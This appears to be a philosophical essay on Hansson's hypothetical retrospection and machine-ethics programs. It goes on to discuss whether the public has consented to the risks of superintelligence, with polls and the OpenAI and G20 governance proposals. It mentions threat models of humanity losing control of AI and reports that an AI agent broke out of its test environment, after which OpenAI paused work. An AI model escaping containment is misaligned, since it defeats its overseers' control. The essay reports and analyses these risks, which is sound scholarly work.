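Probabilities enter the method as reasons that someone can give, not as weights in a sum. If a measure is useful in only one branch, people can validly argue for it by showing that the branch is likely, or against it by showing that the branch is unlikely. They don't always need numbers to do this. The factory owner may be unable to estimate the chance of a fire but still know that a fire is more likely in a timber store than in a building full of bricks.

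Expected utility can also serve as an argument, especially when the aim is to maximise or minimise a total over many similar events. In the region deciding about seat belts, a government that left them optional would look back on about 100 more deaths in a year than if it had made them compulsory. That would be very hard to defend if it had wanted to reduce road deaths. A government that objected to compulsory belts as paternalistic would have a different defence, because it would be rejecting that aim.

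Hansson sees two main differences between hypothetical retrospection and expected utility maximisation. Hypothetical retrospection doesn't require people to assign an exact probability to every possible event, or to use those probabilities as weights in every decision, as expected utility maximisation does.

This matters most when people know only that something might happen. *Coping with the Unpredictable Effects of Future Technologies* discusses arguments that draw a conclusion from the mere possibility that an action will have certain consequences. Such arguments are easy to invent and can often support opposite conclusions, since a new technology might cause a disaster or prevent one. The article proposes looking for possibilities that point in different directions, checking them scientifically, testing them for symmetry and assessing how serious they are. After these steps, it uses hypothetical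 retrospection to find a course of action that will be defensible afterwards.

### How uncertainty can widen what is permitted

Hansson also proposes that uncertainty about the facts tends to give people more moral freedom, a principle he calls uncertainty transduction. For example, a man wants to buy his wife a theatre ticket for her birthday and has to choose between two plays. If he knows which one she would prefer, he will probably feel obliged to choose it. If he has only a very uncertain idea of her preferences, he may feel free to choose the play he would rather see himself.

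The same can happen when people are uncertain about the probabilities. In another example, a doctor has to choose between two drugs that differ only in their chance of curing the patient, which an expert committee puts at 70 per cent for drug A and 80 per cent for drug B. If these figures are well founded and apply to this patient, there is a good case that the doctor must prescribe B. If they are uncertain, she has more freedom to prescribe A, even if the uncertainty gives her no reason to raise or lower either figure.

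Hansson leaves it to the reader to apply hypothetical retrospection to this example. The relevant viewpoint is one where the doctor has prescribed A and the patient is still ill. If the figures were reliable, she has to admit that she knew another drug was more likely to work and had no good reason not to use it. If the committee had relied on a few small, conflicting studies, she can answer that nobody knew which drug was better and that she had more experience with A. She could defend prescribing B in either case, so both drugs are acceptable choices when the evidence is uncertain.

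Hansson connects this with an influential account of why clinical trials are permissible. On this account, doctors may assign patients to treatments at random because they don't know which treatment is best. If the doctors did know, random assignment would be hard to defend to a patient who got a worse treatment.

A company that tries to exploit the principle by never testing a chemical would have to defend that decision to a neighbour who had fallen ill. It could truthfully say that it didn't know the chemical was dangerous, but the neighbour has a good complaint if the chemical was suspect and a test would have been cheap. Similarly, the husband has a better excuse for choosing his own favourite play if he couldn't easily have found out what his wife likes. Hansson claims only that uncertainty generally increases moral freedom, and accepts that its effects can go in different directions.

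### From hindsight to the no-risk principle

Hansson presents the method as a framework for moral argument rather than a complete moral theory. He compares it to Rawls's original position, where people choose principles from behind a veil of ignorance, rather than to the principles themselves. Unlike Rawls, he applies his framework directly to the decision at hand instead of first deriving general rules from it. He also asks us to imagine situations that could really happen, in which we can see who exposed whom to a risk and who benefited.

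Suppose the town with one factory approves it, and Ms Smith, who lives in the east, later falls ill from its emissions. The planners can tell her that people in the west gained more than people in the east lost. Hansson observes that this is not normally a good enough answer in everyday morality. I may not inflict even a minor loss on you against your wish so that I or someone else can gain more. If the answer wouldn't be good enough for Ms Smith after she fell ill, the planners can't rely on it when they decide whether to expose her to the risk.

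The method leads to the no-risk principle by replacing a small probability spread over 1,000 people with a particular person who has suffered harm, which encourages us to judge the risk as we would judge the harm itself. Hansson accepts that stronger reasons will override the right against risk more often than they override the right against harm.

A convinced utilitarian could imagine Ms Smith's illness as vividly as Hansson does and still believe that the larger gains in the west justified it. Using the method, the utilitarian has to say so to a particular person, but the claim that one person's gains don't simply cancel out another's losses has to come from people's existing moral views. Those who already hold this view about harm will find it harder to set aside when they consider risk.

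Looking back from each branch also helps to explain why many ordinary risks are acceptable. Hansson argues that in every realistic alternative where others are forbidden to drive near me, I am forbidden to drive too. So if a car hits me, I can't compare my injury with a life in which I drove wherever I liked and nobody drove near me. I have to weigh the risk together with the benefits of the system it belongs to, which leads to the reciprocity criterion.

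In this article, Hansson requires only that the system work to the exposed person's advantage, and refers to his 2003 article for the details. He leaves out the condition that the system be equitable, but hypothetical retrospection gives a reason to restore it. The designers of the society with two classes of workers would have known from the start that an injured lower-class worker could ask why people like him had to do all the dangerous work.

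Hansson suggests that the method might also help people agree. In his experience of risk management, disagreements after an accident are mostly about who should have prevented it, not about what should have been done. If imagining an accident beforehand had the same effect, people might agree on the precautions in time to take them. He had no data from applications of the method, so he left this as an open question. He is more confident about a short version for risk managers: "make a decision that you can defend also if an accident happens".

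## Does hypothetical retrospection guide decisions well?

Hansson himself raises the objection that hypothetical retrospection is redundant because people who use it apply only the knowledge and moral values they already have. A factory owner who imagines a fire before deciding on an alarm, for example, does not learn how likely a fire is, so he might as well judge the alternatives directly. Hansson answers that hindsight adds realism, which makes people think more seriously and concretely and can change their conclusions. He compares it to considering a decision from the perspective of the other people it concerns, which few of us would call redundant even though it also provides no new facts.

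The comparison works, but it means that the method's value depends partly on the psychology of the person using it. Someone who already thinks carefully about everyone a decision might hurt has little to gain from hypothetical retrospection. For other people, vividly imagining an accident may correct a careless judgement, but it may also distort a sound one.

### What an imagined accident can teach

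People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Hansson allows only criticism based on what the agent knew when choosing, which seems to protect his method from this bias. But he also says that a serious accident gives us a reason to ask whether we were justified in thinking it so improbable. Only a real accident gives us that reason, because imagining one provides no evidence about its probability.

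Suppose an inspector tells the owner that the chance of a fire is 1 in 1,000. The owner is 90 per cent sure that the inspector is right, and thinks the chance is 1 in 10 if the inspector is wrong. His overall probability of a fire should be 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about 1.1 per cent. If there is a fire, he should become about 92 per cent sure that the inspector was wrong (0.01 ÷ 0.0109). Blaming himself for not having known this would be hindsight bias. But if he simply used the inspector's figure, he underestimated the danger by a factor of about 11, a mistake he could have avoided. Imagining the fire beforehand may help him notice that mistake in time.

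If f(a, v) in Hansson's formula depends only on what the owner knew and valued when he chose, it is hard to see why it should vary between branches, and looking for its largest value would be pointless. The best answer is probably that different branches give rise to different complaints. After a fire, injured workers ask why there were no sprinklers. If the owner buys sprinklers and there is no fire, a worker who has lost a finger in an unguarded machine asks why he spent the money on sprinklers. We can judge both complaints by what the owner knew and still find one harder to answer. On this reading, imagining the branches helps him consider everyone who might have a complaint.

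### Does the method reward defensive choices?

A doctor who is afraid of lawsuits may order a scan for every headache, so that she can defend herself if a patient turns out to have a tumour. Hypothetical retrospection doesn't automatically favour such caution, because Hansson tells us to look for the branches in which each alternative, including the cautious ones, is hardest to defend. The doctor also has to imagine defending the scan to a patient who had a dangerous operation on a growth that would never have troubled him.

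In reality, that patient may never find out that the operation was unnecessary, so someone who only wants to avoid accusations can ignore him. Hypothetical retrospection is meant for people who want to act defensibly, and they have to consider him. The two aims are easy to confuse, especially in organisations that punish visible failures and overlook the harm caused by caution.

Hansson's short version for risk managers is more open to this confusion. He tells them to make a decision that they can defend "also" if an accident happens. A worried manager could easily miss the word "also", which is the only reminder of the branches without an accident, where money spent on sprinklers might have done more good elsewhere.

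### Does the result depend on which branches one thinks of?

Adding a branch can raise an alternative's largest value of f but never lower it. In the earlier example, the largest values were 8 for no protection, 0 for the fire alarm and 4 for the sprinklers. Suppose somebody points out that a false alarm could cause a crush on the stairs, and the owner gives this branch a 5. The sprinklers are now the best choice. If somebody then points out that a sprinkler pipe could burst and ruin a store of medicines, and the owner gives this branch a 6, the alarm is the best choice again. His decision seems to depend on when people stop thinking of new problems.

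Expected utility is less sensitive to this, because a new branch with a probability of one in a million hardly changes the total unless the loss is enormous. Hansson's partial reply is that probabilities affect f. If a crush on the stairs was extremely unlikely, the owner can say so in his defence, and the value should be close to 0 instead of 5.

Searching some alternatives harder than others is therefore a greater danger than including far-fetched branches. People who dislike a plan will look harder for ways it could go wrong, and each serious one they find counts against it. A council could reduce this bias by asking different people to find the worst branches of each alternative. It should also consider its own future conduct. Kolker and colleagues, citing Hansson's 2013 book, report that he sees no reason to leave out branches that depend on the decision-maker's later choices, since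 people cannot fully control what they will do. For example, an owner who intends to test his alarm every month should consider the branch in which he stops testing it.

### Where do the judgements come from?

Hansson's method is not a complete moral theory, so people have to draw on their existing moral views to set the values of f. A utilitarian and a believer in rights will often disagree about those values.

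In *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, van de Poel (2025) lists nine principles for deciding which risks are acceptable, including Hansson's reciprocity criterion, and considers what to do if we are unsure which is right. One proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. For each moral theory, we multiply the strength of its support for an option by our confidence in the theory, then add up the results. In an invented example about a pandemic, a decision-maker has 30 per cent confidence in utilitarianism, 50 per cent in a theory of social justice and 20 per cent in libertarianism. Using van de Poel's assumed scores, a full lockdown gets 31 points, while a partial lockdown and no lockdown get 26 each.

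Van de Poel rejects this procedure, partly because different theories may have no common scale. His other main reason resembles Hansson's concern about defending a decision. A minister could not justify the lockdown to a bankrupt shopkeeper by saying it scored 31. She would have to give the moral reasons behind the score, such as the danger to elderly people, and say why they mattered more than the shop. Van de Poel prefers deliberation in which people try to make their principles and judgements cohere, instead of applying a decision rule.

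Hypothetical retrospection could be useful in such deliberation because it produces concrete judgements against which people can test their principles. But it cannot settle a dispute between people whose principles differ. Expected utility doesn't supply its own values either, but once it has values and probabilities, the calculation can give a surprising answer. With Hansson's formula, there is little left to work out once we have the values of f. To set them, we have to judge how wrong it was to choose an alternative, given what we knew, which is very close to the question we wanted the method to answer.

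### Turning the method into a program

Researchers in machine ethics, who try to build moral reasoning into computers, have to make these judgements explicit. In the 2023 program by Kolker and colleagues, each branch supports an argument that it was acceptable to choose the action that led to it. An argument from a branch of another action can attack this one if the answer to two critical questions is yes:

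1. Did this branch violate a moral principle that the other branch did not?
2. Did this action have a greater probability of violating the principle than the other action?

The first question is about what happened, and the second is about what the agent could have foreseen. If an attack succeeds, the agent has good reason to criticise the choice afterwards, which the researchers call negative retrospection.

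The simplest example, which comes from Hansson, is a choice between an apple and a coin toss. Heads wins a holiday in Hawaii, and tails wins nothing. Someone who takes the apple can complain afterwards that she gave up an even chance of something far better. Someone who tosses the coin and loses would have been better off with the apple, but can still say that the chance of a holiday was worth more. The program therefore chooses the coin toss.

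It does not require a figure for how many apples a holiday is worth. The researchers put the holiday in a higher class of utilities, so no number of apples can outweigh it. They admit that this goes too far, because even a tiny chance of a holiday would outweigh a free apple every day for life.

Their main test involves a university's automated library. A student starts revising the night before an exam, and the system has data showing that all the other students have borrowed a certain book. If it recommends the book, there is a 60 per cent chance that the student will use it. The chance of passing is 70 per cent with the book and 30 per cent without it. But the recommendation would misuse the other students' data, and there is a 5 per cent chance that they would find out.

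The recommendation raises the student's chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. The table shows what the program chooses under five sets of moral assumptions, with expected utilities where there is a single scale.

| What matters | Recommend the book | Say nothing | Program's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passing (+1) | 0.54 | 0.30 | Recommend |
| Passing (+1), others finding out (−1) | 0.49 | 0.30 | Recommend |
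| Passing (+1), others finding out (−5) | 0.29 | 0.30 | Say nothing |
| Others finding out is immeasurably worse than failing | No single scale | No single scale | Say nothing |
| Passing (+1) and a duty not to misuse data | No single scale | No single scale | Say nothing |

In the last case, neither action is fully acceptable. Recommending the book breaks the duty in every branch, while saying nothing is open to criticism only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7. The program chooses the action with the greatest total probability of acceptable branches, so it says nothing, which scores 0.3 against 0 for recommending the book.

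In the first three cases, the program chooses the action with the higher expected utility. It has to do this whenever utilitarianism is the only theory and all utilities are on one scale, because the second critical question protects the action with the highest expected utility from every attack, while every other action has at least one branch that it cannot defend. At the leaking gas plant, the program would send in the repairman, as a utilitarian would. The program can avoid the results Hansson objects to only if a programmer adds another moral principle, so Kolker and colleagues are right to say that they extend existing ways of evaluating actions rather than replace them.

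The program also relies on the programmer to supply the branches, whereas Hansson expects people to search for them. The researchers leave open how to treat harm that someone is compensated for before a branch ends, and they warn that combining incompatible theories may produce the worst of both.

### Should Hal steal the insulin?

In 2025 Kolker and colleagues extended the program to policies, which specify what to do at each step as events unfold. Their test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some but has not given him permission to take it. His next delivery is two hours away, and he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour he waits.

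If Hal waits for both hours, his chance of survival is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If he steals the insulin immediately, the probability is 0.6 that both he and Carla will live, 0.15 that only Hal will die, 0.15 that only Carla will die and 0.1 that both will die. The expected number of deaths is 0.84 if he waits and 0.5 if he steals, so a utilitarian who counts only deaths would tell him to steal.

The researchers combine utilitarianism with a rule against stealing. Waiting is open to criticism if Hal dies, because stealing would have offered better prospects, so its probability of negative retrospection is 0.84. Stealing always breaks the rule, so it is open to criticism in every branch, even the one in which both survive, and its probability of negative retrospection is 1. The program therefore ranks waiting above stealing.

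Many people would agree that Hal should leave the insulin alone, but probably because taking it gives Carla a 25 per cent chance of dying. That risk does not affect the figure of 1. Suppose Carla had plenty of spare insulin, and taking some would certainly save Hal without endangering her. Every branch after the theft would still break the rule, so the figure would still be 1, and the program would still select the option that gives Hal an 84 per cent chance of dying. Users can rank one theory above another, so they could try to avoid this result by ranking the saving of lives above the rule against stealing. But the result shows what happens when a program counts how often an agent is open to criticism without weighing how serious the criticism is.

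### Two rules that can disagree

Unlike the program, Hansson's formula takes into account how serious violations are, because it compares the worst violations that the alternatives can lead to. Kolker and colleagues, citing his 2013 book, describe his view as favouring the action that is most acceptable in its most probable branches, but the formula in his 2007 article does not do that.

Suppose a ferry company has promised to take 200 islanders to the mainland. Just before departure, an engineer finds a fault that gives the ferry a 2 per cent chance of sinking with everyone on board. If the company cancels the trip, it breaks its promise and the passengers lose a day's pay. The program in this example has two principles, to keep promises and to do no harm. The values of f in the table are again illustrative.

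| Option | f if the ferry is safe | f if the ferry sinks | Largest f | Probability of criticism in the program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancel | 1 | Cannot happen | 1 | 100% |
| Sail | 3 | 9 | 9 | 2% |

Under Hansson's rule, the company should cancel, because a broken promise is much easier to defend than 200 deaths. The program would let the ferry sail, since cancelling is certain to break a promise and sailing will probably do no harm. Adding utilitarianism would not help, because even though sailing has a far worse expected utility, the program would still record a criticism of it only in the branch where the ferry sinks.

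The example also shows a second difference between Hansson's method and the program. The company deserves criticism even if the ferry arrives safely, because it gambled with its passengers' lives. Hansson can allow for this, which is why that branch gets a 3. But the program first checks whether the branch itself contains a violation, and a safe arrival contains no harm. The careless brick thrower raises the same difficulty. A programmer could add a principle against recklessly imposing risk, but would first have to decide which risks are reckless.

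Hansson's rule fits the purpose of the method better, which is to make decisions that people can stand by whatever happens. If the ferry sank, the company that let it sail would struggle to justify its decision to the families of the drowned by saying that criticism had been unlikely. His rule still allows some voyages, since a small enough chance of sinking would make f low in both branches.

The program's rule does have a practical advantage, because applying it requires knowing only whether a principle has been violated. Hansson's rule requires comparing the seriousness of different violations, such as a theft and a death, and many theories of duty provide no way to do this. Probability could also be useful when the worst violations under two alternatives are equally serious. Hansson's formula then allows either alternative, and it seems reasonable to choose the one less likely to result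 in such a violation.

### Does it improve people's decisions?

In 2007, Hansson had no data from applications of hypothetical retrospection, and there still seems to be no published experiment on whether it helps people make better moral decisions. Kolker and colleagues say that the method resonates with people, but their examples show only how a program handles invented cases.

The nearest evidence comes from a related exercise called a premortem, in which one imagines that something has gone wrong and looks for the reasons. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested whether different prompts help AI language models predict events. A prompt that combined hypothetical scenarios with a premortem improved the average score by only 0.004 over the control prompt, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.48). None of the prompts made a statistically significant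 difference after correction for multiple comparisons.

This is weak evidence for or against Hansson's method. The study measured the accuracy of forecasts, while he hopes that people will take possible harm to others more seriously, which they could do without predicting it any better. It also tested language models, which may not respond to an imagined accident as people do.

Researchers could test the method by giving three groups the same decisions about risk. One group would judge the alternatives directly, another would use the full method, and a third would imagine only accidents. After learning the outcomes, all participants would say whether they still thought they had chosen rightly, given what they knew at the time. If the full method works, its users should stand by their choices more often than the other groups, whether the outcome was good or bad. The third group's answers would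 show whether thinking only about accidents leads people to take precautions they later find excessive. Independent judges would also have to assess the decisions, since people may stand by a bad one simply because they have practised defending it.

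## Has the public consented to the risks of advanced AI?

After an accident, the best defence is often that the people exposed had agreed to the risk. A surgeon whose patient dies can say this if the patient knew the dangers and chose the operation. The companies developing the most capable AI systems would find this defence harder to make, because their work may endanger everyone alive. Some researchers fear that these companies will build a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task, and that humanity could lose control of it and even die out.

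The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, with a taxi driver who wants to jump a bridge that has begun to lift. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks first, and a sensible passenger would refuse. Häggström writes that Altman, by contrast, has asked few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

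### Informed consent outside medicine

A patient gives informed consent when she understands what a treatment involves and is free to refuse it. Her refusal stops the treatment only for her, so doctors can respect every patient's answer. But a dam holds back the river for everyone in the valley or for no one, so if one resident's refusal counts, it stops the dam for all the others.

Hansson discusses this difficulty in *Informed Consent out of Context* (2006). As Häggström explains, giving each person a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people, which is the same stalemate that requiring actual agreement leads to. But anything less "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", and Hansson thinks it would be inappropriate to call that informed consent. A veto is unworkable with eight billion people, because even if only one in a million refused, there would be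 8,000 refusals.

Häggström also cites Varelius (2008) on extending informed consent in general, and Wong (2016) on extending it to geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale changes to the climate. Häggström considers geoengineering perhaps the closest analogy to superhuman AI in the literature, because both could affect virtually everyone on the planet. A person could not escape the effects of reflective particles in the upper atmosphere by objecting to them, or those of a superintelligence by never using a computer.

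Perhaps a group can consent even if some of its members don't. Suppose a village votes to accept a dam. The villagers who voted against it have not consented, but they may have good reason to accept the result if they had a fair say and knew what the others knew. Such a vote is better described as authorisation than as consent. Authorisation doesn't settle every complaint. The majority in the west of a town could vote to put a dangerous factory in the east, and the reciprocity criterion would forbid this despite the vote.

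Voters could make an informed decision about advanced AI even though nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. People who volunteer for the first trial of a drug accept risks that nobody can yet measure, and their consent is valid if the doctors have told them that the risks are uncertain. Voters would similarly need to hear what AI developers know and where they are guessing.

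### Häggström's demand for a democratic decision

Häggström concludes that the medical notion of informed consent is not well suited to projects that affect whole societies, but that AI companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent". Apart from the risk of extinction, he expects the companies' plans, even if they succeed, to wreak havoc in the labour market and transform every part of society. Proceeding without clear democratic consent seems to him an injustice to everyone. He wants elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters are well informed about it, and in August 2025 he wrote that none of this existed.

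His standard is very demanding. Voters choose between parties on dozens of issues at once, and few laws would be legitimate if each needed its own campaign and a well-informed electorate. It is also unclear which countries' elections would count. An election in the United States, where several of the leading companies are based, would exclude about 96 per cent of the world's population, who would also be exposed to the risk.

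### Do people consent by using AI?

Most people are free to choose whether to use AI, and many have chosen to. In surveys reported in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who said they used AI daily for personal activities rose from 14 to 21 per cent between April and November 2025, and the share who said they never did fell from 51 to 38 per cent. One could take this growth as a sign of public approval.

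OpenAI has made a more careful version of this argument. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), Altman and the company decided that the best way to a safe future was to give many people the technology, so that they could get used to it and quickly expose its flaws. On this view, the public learns enough to judge AI by using it.

People learn from using AI, but by using it they consent to few of its risks. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe may accept the risk of a bad one, but she has not accepted the risks of a far more powerful system that the company builds later, partly with her money. She also can't accept those risks for anyone else, just as airline passengers can't consent on behalf of Jeb, the Amish farmer under the flight path. In NORC's November survey of 1,090 adults, 38 per cent never used AI. That was all they could do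 to opt out, and it would not protect them from a superintelligence.

Even people who use AI often have misgivings about it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans' use of AI has increased while their views of it have grown more negative. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a science teacher in Utah who regularly uses AI to prepare assignments and tests, but is deeply concerned about its effects on children and frustrated that the president opposes regulating it. Treating her use of AI as consent to its risks would ignore these concerns.

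### Do elected governments authorise the risk?

A stronger argument is that governments have already decided. Parliaments seldom hold referendums on chemical plants or air traffic. They pass general laws, and voters who dislike the results can elect somebody else. Hansson himself wants the rules about risk to be settled through politics, not by experts. Ortutay and Sanders report that US President Donald Trump has publicly resisted slowing AI development because he is concerned that China would gain an advantage. They add that 67 per cent of Americans disapprove of how he handles AI. However, an elected government can act legitimately even when its policy is unpopular.

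The strength of this argument depends on what the government decided. If legislators have never considered whether a company may try to build a superintelligence, the lack of a ban is weak evidence that they meant to allow it. The argument also requires that voters have some way to change the policy. About four in ten Americans trust neither main party on AI. Häggström had complained that AI was absent from election campaigns. That changed before the midterm elections of November 2026, when data centres became a prominent issue in major races, but being able to vote against a local data centre does not give people a choice about superintelligence.

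The usual case for letting a government decide on behalf of people who voted against it rests partly on the next election, when those people might reverse its mistakes. Human extinction would leave nobody to hold that election. A general mandate may therefore be enough to approve a chemical plant, which a later government can close, without being enough to approve a risk of extinction. American voters also can't authorise their government to accept a risk on behalf of people in Kenya or Peru.

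### Did earlier technologies need a vote?

The public has not voted on AI, just as it did not vote on the steam engine or electricity. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that AI, "like others before", will give people more capability and agency, but on a far larger scale than those inventions did. He still thinks social choices should steer AI's direction, which is what he meant by saying that "society and the model will evolve together" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, 2026).

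Cars developed in roughly this way. People learned how cars affected their towns by living with them, and then introduced speed limits, driving tests and compulsory insurance. If people had voted on cars in 1890, they would have been judging something they couldn't yet imagine, and they might have rejected cars and gone without motor ambulances as a result.

This is a good argument about technologies that cause harm gradually, because people can learn from the early accidents, but it doesn't apply to a harm that could be worldwide and irreversible the first time it happened. Häggström finds the first nuclear test, in July 1945, the most striking precedent. Physicists on the project thought it very unlikely that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, but the report on the question concluded that further work was "highly desirable". The test went ahead without a vote,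 and few people would now recommend making such decisions that way.

OpenAI's leaders have themselves treated superintelligence as a special case. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would be more powerful than any technology humanity had yet had to deal with. They thought the world's population should democratically set the limits for AI, but admitted that they didn't yet know how to design a mechanism for doing so. They were content with ordinary regulation for the AI systems of the time, whose risks they compared to those of other internet technologies. The comparison with electricity may therefore justify releasing a chatbot without a vote, but OpenAI's leaders have not thought it enough to justify building superintelligence without one.

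They also argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. If so, a public refusal might achieve little. But people have not consented to a risk merely because they can't prevent it. The same statement proposed that developers might agree to limit how fast AI capabilities grow each year, which implies that the pace of development is still open to choice.

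### What do people say they want?

The table compares three surveys that asked Americans whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. The newest is AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), which polled 2,140 American adults in late September and has a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. The others are Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and an older survey described in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*.

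| Survey | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIMS, 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | Not reported |

The surveys used different samples and wording, so the increase since 2023 is only approximate. A large majority of Democrats (76 per cent) and a smaller majority of Republicans (54 per cent) told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect the economy negatively than positively* (2026) reports a poll from May and June in which majorities of Democrats, independents, Republicans and every age group said the same.

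Many of the people who think AI is developing too fast presumably still want its benefits, only later or with more safeguards. About half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to promote technological innovation, while about eight in ten thought this about keeping AI under human control. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel. Some 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and only 9 per cent the reverse, but 37 per cent felt both equally.

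The answers also depend on how pollsters put the question. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* mentions a poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in which 72 per cent of Americans preferred to slow AI down and 8 per cent to speed it up. When the question included more detail, the share who preferred to slow down stayed the same, but the share who preferred to speed up rose to 15 per cent. Polls like these can't replace a decision, since the respondents have usually heard no evidence and their answers bind nobody. They are still good evidence against the claim that the American public has quietly agreed to the current pace, though they don't show what people in other countries think.

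### Public support as a condition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a Statement on Superintelligence whose signatories want governments to ban the development of superintelligence until two conditions are met: scientists broadly agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and the project has "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the AI pioneer Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the first supporters. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later reported over 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates.

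One of the two conditions can be met without the other. A regulator can find that a drug is safe enough to sell, and a patient can still refuse to take it. Similarly, scientists might agree that a superintelligence would be controllable while the public preferred a world without one. As with Hansson's right against risk, the burden is on those who want to go ahead, so a developer can't treat public silence as permission.

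But the signatories don't define strong public buy-in. It might mean a two-thirds majority in one country or a majority in every country, and a dictatorship could just announce that its people were in favour. A company could also win buy-in by advertising the benefits and playing down the risks, but that wouldn't be informed consent.

Zvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64 per cent agreement with their position and 5 per cent support for the status quo. The findings quoted beneath plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) describe that status quo as "fast, unregulated development". If respondents saw those words, few were likely to choose the status quo. The 64 per cent figure is more informative because it counts people who thought nobody should develop superhuman AI without proof of its safety, which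 is the Statement's scientific condition. Someone could hold this view and be happy to leave the decision to experts once the proof existed.

### Who should agree on the limits?

Two proposals published on 30 November 2026 would give the decision to different people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that AI laboratories would agree on these limits among themselves. The laboratories could loosen the limits as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

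The same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an agreement among states. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would have four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers tell governments and the public about risks and incidents; independent experts check how developers manage those risks; and the public can be confident that AI does good and is kept from bad actors. Burnham said that elected governments must shape AI's future. Koopman (2026) reports in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* that Burnham had already said in September that governments, not technology companies, should take the biggest decisions about AI.

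| | Altman and Brockman | British government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who agrees | AI laboratories | States |
| What they agree on | Limits on capability, with safeguards required to pass each one | Human control, disclosure, independent checks and beneficial use |
| Who checks | Not specified | Independent experts |
| The public's part | "Society" decides how far AI should exceed human intelligence | Elected governments act for it, and it learns about the risks |

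Under the first proposal, the people who impose the risk would also set its limits, as if two factory owners agreed how much smoke the town should breathe. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. But Constantin points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories respected it or what would happen if they didn't. Unless someone answers these questions, everyone else's safety will depend on companies that can change the rules at will, which is close to what republican philosophers call domination.

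The British proposal is closer to authorisation, because voters can remove at least some of the governments that would sign. Others in the G20, such as those of China and Saudi Arabia, don't face free elections, and most countries have no seat of their own. An agreement would also need the United States, whose president opposes a slowdown. The guardrails would provide much of the information that informed consent needs, but none of them requires anyone to ask the public whether to go ahead.

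One clear advantage of the laboratories' proposal is that they could act on it before governments agree. OpenAI says it stopped work on its strongest models for a time in September, after an AI agent had broken out of its test environment, and that this had "a real competitive cost". Shared limits would reduce that competitive disadvantage for any company that wanted to be careful. Laboratories don't need the world's permission to hold back, just as a factory doesn't need its neighbours' permission to emit less smoke. But patients waiting for a treatment that AI might help to find could fairly ask laboratories not to hold back for longer than necessary.

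Passing a limit, however, exposes people to a new risk. The two proposals could be combined, with laboratories agreeing on the first limits now and governments deciding when anyone may exceed them. To give the public a say in that decision, the Manchester Compact would also need to bar developers from passing a limit until the legislatures of the participating countries had debated the evidence and voted to allow it.

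## Is AI development a fair exchange of risks and benefits?

Even if legislatures voted to accept a risk, the majority might benefit while other people bear the risk. Under the reciprocity criterion, which is a separate test, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. To apply this test to AI, we need to know who bears the risks, who gets the benefits and what would happen otherwise.

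### Who decides, who benefits and who is exposed?

Hansson and his colleague Hermansson published a model for such cases in 2007. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026) explain in *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* that it distinguishes between the people exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide about it. One person can belong to all three groups. For example, a motorist decides to drive, benefits from the journey and may die in a crash.

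The model includes seven questions. How much do the exposed people benefit? Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair? If not, could redistribution or compensation make it fairer? How far do the exposed people decide about the risk themselves? Do they have all the relevant information? Are there some who can't be informed or included in the decision? Do the decision-makers benefit from other people's exposure?

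The table applies the model to AI. Ordinary risks include fraud, bad advice and faulty software. A catastrophe means AI kills everyone or permanently takes control from people.

| Group | Decides? | Benefits? | Exposed to ordinary risks? | Exposed to catastrophe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | Yes | Pay, profits and influence | Much like other users | Yes |
| Users | Only about their own use | Directly | Yes | Yes |
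| Non-users | No | Indirectly, if at all | Yes | Yes |
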